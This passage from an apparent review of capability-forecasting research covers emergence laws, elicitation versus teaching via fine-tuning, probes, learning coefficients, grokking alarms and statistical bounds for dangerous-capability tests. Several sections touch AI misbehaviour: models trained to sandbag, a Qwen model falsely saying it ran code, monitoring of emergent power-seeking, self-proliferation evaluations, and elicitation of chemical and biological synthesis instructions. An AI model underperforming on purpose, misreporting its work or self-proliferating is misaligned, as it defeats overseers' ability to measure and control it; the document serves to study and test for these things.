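The researchers fit the constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results of many fine-tuning runs. To forecast the result of plain prompting, they set $D$ to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

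Suppose that $k=0.01$, $\alpha=2$ and $C=1.8$, with natural logarithms. The bend is at a loss of 2.53 with 5,000 examples, at 2.19 with 500, and at 1.83 with the five examples in a prompt. A model with a loss of 2.0 would score at chance when prompted but above chance after training on 500 examples. A forecaster could measure the bends for 5,000 and 500 examples on existing models and extrapolate to the bend for five.

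The tests covered MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used the larger models to find the true point of emergence.

| Task | Error in the predicted loss | True point inside the 90% interval | Longest successful lead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
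| MMLU | 0.041 | No | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | Yes | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | Yes | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | No | 2.3 times |

The last column compares the compute used to train the strongest model in the fit with the compute used to train the first model that showed the ability. A 4.3-fold lead is much smaller than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 coding forecast, but that forecast used only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

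### Where the forecasts failed

Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if its error is at most 0.1 in loss. This is fairly generous, since the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models differ by that amount. The intervals were also too narrow on two of the four tasks. On CoLA, the ability appeared before the interval began, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a warning.

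Forecasts got worse quickly with less data. Leaving out the strongest checkpoint on CommonsenseQA raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, and the interval around the new forecast was also far from the true value. On GSM8K, the 3.9-fold lead comes from a successful forecast, but a fit that used more checkpoints narrowly failed. Forecasts also depended on which examples were chosen. Snell and colleagues normally drew two random subsets of each size. On CommonsenseQA, using only one draw gave an error of 1.557, and using only the other gave 0.035. A forecaster who did not yet know the answer would have had no obvious way to know which draw to use.

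These were retrospective tests, because the larger models already existed. The one real forecast concerned APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test.

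It is also unclear why fine-tuning shifts the point of emergence. On MMLU, adding worked examples to the prompt barely moved it, and so did prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs and leaves the weights unchanged. A very small update to the weights moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning makes an ability form faster or brings out one that already exists.

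### Teaching an ability or revealing it

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning may teach the ability rather than reveal it. This is less of a problem for the emergence law, which depends only on a consistent relationship between fine-tuning data and the point of emergence. But it matters a great deal when assessing what a model can do now, because people with few resources could bring out an ability it already has.

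The same question applies to the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned models on the same task data before comparing them. Most of the apparent emergence disappeared, including cases that the choice of metric could not explain, and MMLU accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. The smaller models may have had relevant knowledge but little practice with the task, or fine-tuning may have supplied some of the missing ability.

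Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\right).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, at a loss of 2 bits per answer, and ends at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The total is about 1.9 bits if nearly all of the improvement follows the first example, and about 950 bits if the loss falls steadily. Both runs have the same starting and final scores, but fine-tuning seems to have revealed an existing ability in the first run and taught a new one in the second.

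In experiments across several model families, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold only 400 bytes, which leaves little room for new knowledge.

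Fast learning during fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule, and that early gains may come from learning the answer format.

### Controls

One control is to train on material that does not contain the test answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this to models trained to forget certain facts. They fine-tuned each model on some of those facts and tested it on other, independent ones. Accuracy on the untrained facts rose for three of their four datasets, so that information must still have been in the weights. The fourth dataset consisted of random names and birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that nothing could be recovered from it after they corrected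 an error in the data, which shows that the test can give a negative result. The test suits facts better than skills, because training on some sums can teach a method that works on all the others.

Another control is a model that never had the ability. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers trained to forget particular pictures. This training lowered their accuracy on those pictures to about 50 per cent, and fine-tuning on other pictures brought it back to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed at 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

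A smaller language model can serve as a rough comparison. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version improved substantially on reasoning tasks, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. This suggests that the ability was already partly formed in the largest model, although larger models may learn more from each example.

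The amount of training also needs calibration. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a fraction of the adjustable weights and compared how readily models picked up different behaviours. One Qwen model sometimes falsely said it had run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. When 5 per cent of these weights were trained, the model reached 64 per cent of its full-training score on that behaviour, but zero on two behaviours it had never been seen to show. The difference disappeared when all the weights were trained. The experiments covered behaviours the models were capable of, so the method still needs testing on abilities that a model may lack.

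Very small training sets also give noisy results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), scores after full fine-tuning on four demonstrations varied widely between trials, and varied less with more demonstrations. A model might also underperform deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that one correct demonstration restored full performance in models trained to underperform, but it sometimes also raised the scores of ordinary comparison models.

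A model may have an ability even if fine-tuning brings no improvement. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models in which one behaviour appeared in 49 to 93 per cent of responses after fine-tuning on a related behaviour, but in at most 10 per cent after fine-tuning on others, so a tester who chose the wrong examples would have missed it. Good demonstrations to train on may not exist for abilities beyond those of human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a fine-tuning test does not measure what a model could do with tools or scaffolding, the software that lets it work through a task in many steps.

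## Internal measures and whether they forecast in advance

Fine-tuning tests need good training examples. Internal measures use a checkpoint's weights or activations, so the model does not have to perform the task. Nanda and colleagues computed one such measure, restricted loss, for modular addition, but it required a full account of the finished circuit. Other measures require less knowledge of what the model will learn, and in 2026 several researchers began to score how well they forecast capability gains.

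### Probes across checkpoints

A linear probe takes the activations $h$ from one layer and computes a score for each possible answer $c$,

$$\text{score}_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c.$$

Researchers fit $w_c$ and $b_c$ on some questions and test the probe on others, without changing the model. To follow an ability through training, they usually need a new probe for each checkpoint. Barez and colleagues explain that a network can change how it arranges information as it trains, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another.

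Besides the weak probe results described earlier, Lam-Muir reports an internal signal measured in a recurrent reasoner, a network that applies the same four layers repeatedly to each question, while it was learning to follow chains of relations. The signal, which was meant to respond to a question's content, reached 93.25, compared with 88.5 for a control based on how the network parsed the question and a threshold of 89.5 that Lam-Muir had set beforehand. At that point, the network answered only 2.5 per cent of new two-step questions correctly. The network therefore held some information about the content before it could use that information to answer. But the signal exceeded the threshold by less than four points, and Lam-Muir treats it as a description of one moment in training, not as an estimate of when the ability formed.

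A probe can also succeed on information that the network does not use. Suppose a network's later layers still encode the name of the person in a question, and questions about that person often have the same answer. The probe can learn to predict the answer from the name, even if the network never does. Comparing the probe with an untrained network rules out some but not all explanations of this kind. A stronger test, which Lam-Muir leaves for future work, would change the information inside the network and check whether its answer changes to match.

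Lam-Muir also planned to plot probe accuracy over training, but dropped the plan because the curve would have been misleading. The probe covered only questions the network still got wrong, so questions dropped out as the network learned to answer them. For example, if the probe is right 20 per cent of the time on five easy questions and 4 per cent of the time on five hard ones, its average accuracy is 12 per cent. Once the network can answer the easy questions, the average falls to 4 per cent, even though the probe works as well as before on every question.

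Following a fixed group of questions would solve this, but Lam-Muir could not find a large enough one. Only about 55 per cent of the eligible questions stayed eligible from one checkpoint to the next. Even neighbouring checkpoints never shared the required two questions for each of the forty possible answers. The same problem could affect anyone who tracks a probe on the tasks a model currently fails.

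### The local learning coefficient

A probe needs a target, such as the right answer to a question. The local learning coefficient does not. It measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much, which gives a rough idea of how complex the network's current solution is. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. In the simplest cases, for small $\epsilon$,

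$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable settings run from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $V=2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley has a flatter bottom and $\lambda=1/4$. With ten weights that each contribute a squared term, $\lambda=5$, but if six of those weights stop affecting the loss, $\lambda$ falls to 2.

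Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they moved the weights in small steps that combined the gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They then compared the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

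$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\text{average loss nearby}-\text{loss at the checkpoint}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If low-loss parameter settings are easy to find, the estimate is small. In theory the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network halfway through training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues rely on the estimates being stable in practice.

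They applied the method to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases and the use of position |
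| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, with in-context learning |

The paper reports no notable change in the fifth and last stage. The coefficient fell during the third stage, while the model was still developing the parts it needed for induction, so it does not always rise when a model is developing an ability.

During the second stage, the heads that would later perform induction began to read from and write to the same part of the model's activations before attention patterns or outputs measurably changed. This finding looks more like an early warning, but it came from a separate measure of how heads connect, and Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had already seen which ones became induction heads.

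Researchers can use the coefficient without naming an ability beforehand, but a change in it does not show which ability is forming or whether it matters. Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries by smoothing the curve from a finished training run. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have not yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it occurred. They also describe a refined version that can distinguish types of attention head, but it takes a lot of computation and has been limited to toy models.

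### Features tracked with a shared dictionary

A sparse dictionary breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". Dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints are hard to compare because their features need not correspond. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, which fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once:

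$$\hat x_c=\sum_i f_i\,d_{i,c}+b_c.$$

Here $\hat x_c$ is the reconstructed activation at checkpoint $c$, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current token, which is the same for every checkpoint. The vector $d_{i,c}$ is the feature's direction at checkpoint $c$. If its length is near zero at a checkpoint, the feature is essentially missing there.

Researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on three models of about a billion parameters each, including a Pythia model. To study subject-verb agreement, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change without each feature. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect.

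| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man", often as a singular noun | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

Pythia's accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed steady. The third feature had most of its effect after that, so the model was still changing how it handled agreement while its score was flat. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

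This change is latent, but it may not be progress towards a new capability, since the models could already do the task. The analysis was also retrospective, because Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had shifted, and included the final one. A developer could fit a crosscoder to the checkpoints saved so far, but would still have to work out which of the new features mattered.

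### Good detection with little warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can detect failures reliably but too late to warn of them. The paper studies single responses, not training. Its probes were trained to spot responses that get stuck repeating themselves, with each alarm set to go off on at most 5 per cent of healthy responses in the calibration data. For Mistral-7B, the probe caught 99 per cent of the failures, but its median first alarm came 108 tokens after the repetition began. On two other models, the same kind of probe gave a median warning of 137 and 172 tokens before the repetition began. A standard measure of how well the probes separated good responses from bad ones was above 0.99 for all three models, so it would not have revealed this difference.

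*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a monitor that averages a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts at each training checkpoint and measures how far they have moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. The monitor missed only 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones, so it is useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test of behaviour. However, its median lead time was zero, so it typically gives a developer no time to prepare.

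### Signals that come before grokking

Grokking is a convenient test for early warnings because training accuracy is already perfect during the long wait. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network's activations vary across different directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation in direction $k$, out of $d$ directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

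$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k.$$

The normalised entropy equals 1 when every direction has the same share and 0 when one direction has all of it. On addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 when the network generalised. With 128 directions, that drop is equivalent to going from about 44 equally used directions to about 19.

In all ten runs, entropy fell sharply before the model generalised. The average lead was 1,020 steps, about 7 per cent of the average 14,360 steps to generalisation. Truong and colleagues also describe the warning as entropy crossing a threshold of 0.609. But that number is the average entropy at generalisation, so it was calculated from finished runs. It also does not reliably give a warning, because in at least one run entropy was still 0.654 when the model generalised.

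They also fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

$$\Delta T=245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.70, this predicts generalisation in about 4,700 steps. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so generalisation could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps off. Truong and colleagues report an average error of about 3 per cent on held-out runs, but that is for forecasts made just before generalisation. They also report about 12,000 steps of advance warning, counted from when a run's forecast error first dropped below 20 per cent, which a forecaster could not have recognised at the time.

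There is some evidence that the fall in entropy matters for generalisation. When Truong and colleagues kept entropy up by mixing a little of another example's activations into each example's, generalisation came about 5,000 steps later. But entropy also collapsed in a simpler type of network that never generalised, which would have been a false alarm. On a task about combining permutations, the rule for detecting a sharp fall gave a warning in only five of ten runs, apparently because the networks learned too quickly for it.

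Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a measure based on the order of training updates. Take two batches of examples, $A$ and $B$. Updating the weights on $A$ and then $B$ gives one result, $\theta_{AB}$, and the reverse order gives another, $\theta_{BA}$. The commutator defect is the distance between them, scaled by the sizes of the two steps:

$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert},$$

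where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients and $\eta$ is the step size. A large defect means that the first update substantially changes what the second one does, which happens where the loss surface is strongly curved. The alarm goes off when the defect is above 20 and also ten times its starting level.

Xu tested the alarm on two tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, the alarm went off before the model generalised in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised, with a lead of 800 to 112,000 steps, and did not go off in the remaining run. On the bracket task, it went off before generalisation in all 15, with a lead of 200 to 65,000 steps.

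These leads are long, but the alarm is little help in predicting when generalisation will come. In three bracket runs at the same learning rate, it went off at step 200 every time, but the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu reports a close power-law relation between lead time and the time of generalisation, but much of that fit is automatic. If the alarm always sounds near the start, the lead time nearly equals the time of generalisation.

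The controls suggest that the defect could also raise false alarms. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, it grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never generalised, so a tenfold rise would not distinguish them from networks that did. The direction of the defect may be more informative. On the bracket task, its alignment with the directions the weights were using for learning reached two to three times the chance level shortly before generalisation, but stayed near chance in networks trained without weight decay. Xu also found that adding noise designed to increase the defect sped up learning on both tasks, while suppressing the related updates slowed or prevented it. These results support a causal role for the defect but do not make the alarm's timing more precise.

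*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both lead times and false alarms, using 5 new runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones, while with higher thresholds some alarms came later or not at all. Because only 12 runs did not grok, each false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points.

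### Howe's forecasts of induction

Howe's study of 30 small transformers, introduced in the first section, is the most complete test of an internal measure as a forecast. The networks had two layers and learned an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when the attention score of the previous-token head, the first of the two heads needed for induction, reached 0.10.

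The median lead was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time until induction appeared. The equally well-ranked alarm based on training loss had a median lead of 50 steps. In its worst case, the loss alarm came 25 steps late, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight, which gave it an advantage.

Howe then used the alarm to forecast when induction would appear. He used half the runs to set an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and induction appeared within it in all of the other 15. Because all 30 runs had the same settings, a forecaster could have predicted the full range of arrival times from past runs alone, but that range was 1,750 steps wide, compared with 300 using the alarm.

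For the blind tests, Howe fixed every number in the rule and recorded it publicly before training new models. The first test used a wider network and less repetition, and the interval was right in 10 of 10 runs. The second used a new artificial language, and the interval was right in 9 of 10. Each test also included three blocked runs, in which the model could not learn induction, and the alarm did not go off in any of them.

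Howe also checked public models. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, previous-token heads formed before induction. OLMo-2's checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, for example, had a previous-token head but could not yet do induction. These models can be used to confirm the order but not to test the forecasts properly, because their checkpoints are far apart and there is usually only one run per setting.

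### The trap language and the repaired alarm

The first blocked runs turned out to be an easy test because previous-token heads never formed in them. Howe had expected these heads to form and cause false alarms, but they were useless in that language without repetition. In the trap language described in the first section, the previous token is useful even when nothing repeats. The heads did form there, and they caused a false alarm in all ten blocked runs.

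Howe fixed the problem with a combined alarm, which went off only when the previous-token signal and an early, partial improvement in behaviour appeared at the same evaluation. Howe chose this rule before seeing the results. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn induction, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural signal was not good enough alone either, because it gave brief false alarms in two runs.

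With the repair, the best alarm is not purely internal, and it depends on knowing how induction works well enough to choose both signals. Ten silent runs are also a small sample, since a rule with a 25 per cent false-alarm rate would stay silent in all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The correctly combined alarm was silent in all 33 blocked runs across both languages, which is stronger evidence, although those runs were not all alike.

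### Thresholds that did not transfer

The 975-step gap depended on the speed of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The gap had held in the first two blind tests because the changes made in those tests happened to have little effect on training speed.

Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84 per cent of the way to induction. This suggested a proportional rule:

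$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}}\le t_{\text{event}}\le 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

If the alarm occurs at step 5,000, the rule predicts that induction will arrive between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule passed a third blind test at a new learning rate, with all 5 runs inside the interval. But this interval is 1,250 steps wide, about four times the width of the original, and it covers essentially the whole range seen in the 80 earlier runs. Howe does not know why the fraction is close to 84 per cent, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

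Forecasts of grokking transferred less well. Howe used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and on classifying handwritten digits. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new runs of the same kind. It failed when Howe changed the training method, because the change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. A simple probe still gave thousands of steps of warning after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. Thresholds fitted to one task did not work on the other.

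In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Some networks that would never generalise scored higher on internal measures of progress than successful ones did before generalising. This is a serious problem for any alarm based on a rise in a single measure, because the networks that look most advanced may be ones that never generalise.

### How far the evidence goes

Howe's study is a single-author preprint about one ability in small models. Researchers had already worked out the precursor to induction, and the artificial languages made dozens of training runs possible on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an independent registry. Howe states that the results do not show that the method works on frontier models.

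Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, which fits most of the measures here. Hoogland and colleagues matched stages to known events after training, and Truong and colleagues took their threshold from runs that had already generalised. Howe's blind tests are a narrow exception. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have at least posed the forecasting problem directly for memorisation, where the task is to predict, from smaller models or an unfinished run, which training passages the final model will be able to recite. They consider prospective forecasting of broader, safety-relevant changes underdeveloped.

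For most dangerous abilities, nobody has identified a precursor like the previous-token head. A company would also need blocked runs to measure false alarms, and Howe argues that building a collection of these runs is the most practical next step. This may be feasible for models much larger than toy models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biological knowledge, did not acquire that knowledge. Such models could be used to test whether a proposed alarm stays silent when the ability is not developing, although they cost far more to train than Howe's two-layer networks.

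## Testing for dangerous capabilities when successes are rare or absent

Without a known precursor to watch, developers have to test a model on dangerous tasks directly. Often every attempt fails. How reassuring this is depends on how many attempts the testers made and how many the model will make once people are using it.

### What zero successes can rule out

If a model's pass rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees $n$ failures can reject, at 95 per cent confidence, any pass rate that would make this outcome less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate left is

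$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After ten failures in a row, the upper bound on the pass rate is 26 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures.

This bound applies to a single attempt. A model exactly at the bound after $n$ failed tests has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next $n$ attempts, so the failures cannot rule out such a model. To show that a whole series of attempts carries at most a 1 per cent risk of a success, a tester needs about 300 failed tests for every attempt in the series.

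Long tasks make this expensive. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of roughly $85 for one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 300 failures cost about $25,000, and enough failures to cover a hundred later attempts cost about $2.5 million.

The bound also applies only to the testers' set-up, so the pass rate could exceed it under stronger elicitation, such as fine-tuning.

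### Milestones and expert help

Testers can get more information from each attempt by splitting a task into ordered milestones, putting the agent in a prepared state at the start of each one, and running it a few times from there. Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes it. If each milestone depends only on the one before, the chance of completing the task in one pass is the product of the chances of completing each milestone.

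Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent passes each one 30 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing all four is 0.8 per cent, so 40 attempts at the full task would have a 72 per cent chance of producing no successes. Ten attempts at each milestone would produce about three successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate.

Phuong and colleagues applied the method to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues had assumed beforehand that every pass rate between 0 and 100 per cent was equally likely for each milestone, independently of the others. From each model's forty failures, they calculated a 97.5 per cent probability that its chance of completing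 the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700.

Forty failures on the undivided task would have given a much weaker result, a bound of 8.8 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the lower one depends on the assumption made beforehand. Most of the difference, though, comes from multiplying four small numbers, which is wrong if the milestones are not separate hurdles.

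Phuong and colleagues also had experts guide agents, and measured the help in bits. When an expert picks one of eight possible next actions, that counts as three bits, because a random pick would match it one time in eight. By this reasoning, an agent that needed 20 bits of help would succeed without it about once in a million attempts. But this assumes that every action the expert passed over would have led to failure. If four of the eight actions would have worked, a random pick would succeed half the time, and the expert's choice would be worth only one bit.

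Højmark and colleagues (2024) analysed both methods as estimators of a probability and found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. This could happen if an agent finds a route that skips a milestone, or goes back to fix an earlier mistake that it could not change from the testers' prepared state. An agent that has done the earlier work itself may also know things about the system that it would not know if it started from a prepared state. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a capable model look safe.

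### What a clean sheet supports

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes at any milestone a "clean sheet". They ask what a clean sheet implies about a campaign of many attempts, each at one milestone. The answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

They reanalysed the "Implement paper" record of ten failures at each of four milestones, with a target of at most a 1 per cent risk of completion at 97.5 per cent confidence. If the pass rates are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the probability of a clean sheet is

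$$(1-p_1)^{10}(1-p_2)^{10}(1-p_3)^{10}(1-p_4)^{10}.$$

The data rule out any combination of success rates for which the probability of 40 failures in 40 attempts is below 2.5 per cent. Among the remaining combinations, the chance of four successes in a row is highest when the rates are equal. Solving $(1-p)^{40}=0.025$ gives $p\approx0.088$, so the chance of four successes in a row is at most $p^4$, or about 0.006 per cent.

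If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can finish only by passing all four milestones in a row. In a campaign of $B$ attempts, this winning run can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives $B-3$ possibilities. The total risk is therefore at most

$$(B-3)\,p^4,$$

which stays just under 1 per cent up to $B=169$. (A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185.)

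If the agent keeps every milestone it passes, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign. At a success rate of 8.8 per cent, the risk that it passes all four milestones is 0.8 per cent after ten attempts and 1.2 per cent after eleven, so the same forty failures support the 1 per cent limit for only ten attempts. Over 169 attempts, the agent would average about 15 successes if there were enough milestones, so it would almost certainly pass the four it needs.

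| What a failure erases | Attempts the record supports at 1% risk |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a save point halfway through | at least 20 |
| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

(The middle row applies the paper's general bound to a save point after the second milestone.)

For some dangerous tasks, the bottom row is probably more accurate. An intruder who has obtained a password usually still has it after the next step fails, unless a defender notices and changes it. Active defenders therefore affect both the pass rate at each step and how the risk builds up over many attempts.

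The gap widens for larger campaigns. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, a tester would need about 1,200 failed tests if failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none.

All these figures assume that the agent's success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those it will have in deployment, regardless of what has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. It fails if an agent does better in a state it reached on its own than in a prepared one, or if it learns from its earlier failures. The model also assumes that the agent cannot take alternative routes or skip milestones.

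A shared cause behind several successes can also make the assumption false. Suppose the agent happens to start with the right plan in 5 per cent of campaigns and passes every milestone in those, but passes none in the rest. Tests from fresh starts would show a 5 per cent pass rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25 per cent chance of passing both at the first try, but the true chance is 5 per cent. No number of extra tests at the separate milestones would reveal the error, but full attempts at the task would.

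### Forecasting rare outputs from the riskiest requests

Some dangerous behaviour takes only one reply, and a deployed model receives far more requests than testers can try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using differences between requests. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Most requests may have a negligible probability, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest.

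Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n)=A\,n^{-k},$$

with positive constants $A$ and $k$. This has the same form as OpenAI's law for coding problems, with the number of requests in place of training compute. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set and extend the line.

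For example, suppose the top request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top request in 1,000 has one in a thousand. The logarithm of the probability has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps halving, the top request in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 3 per cent of the time, and the top request in 100,000 about 18 per cent. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 requests would very probably not have seen the behaviour.

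The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 requests designed to obtain instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the pretraining-only versions of those models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling.

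The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when 900 requests were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those based on the ten riskiest requests.

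In another test, closer to the problem of zero successes, Jones and colleagues forecast how often requests would exceed a set elicitation probability, such as 50 per cent. They made forecasts only where such requests were too rare to expect even one in the test set. The forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of six or seven, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

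In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would produce such instructions more than half the time. They also looked at the combined risk from all requests, which can be high even when no single request reliably produces the behaviour. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

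The method extrapolates over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to real deployments with billions of requests, but this was too expensive to check. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Real attackers change their requests in response to what works, and the method does not account for this. Each forecast depends on only ten requests, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast, and the published method does not include an uncertainty interval.

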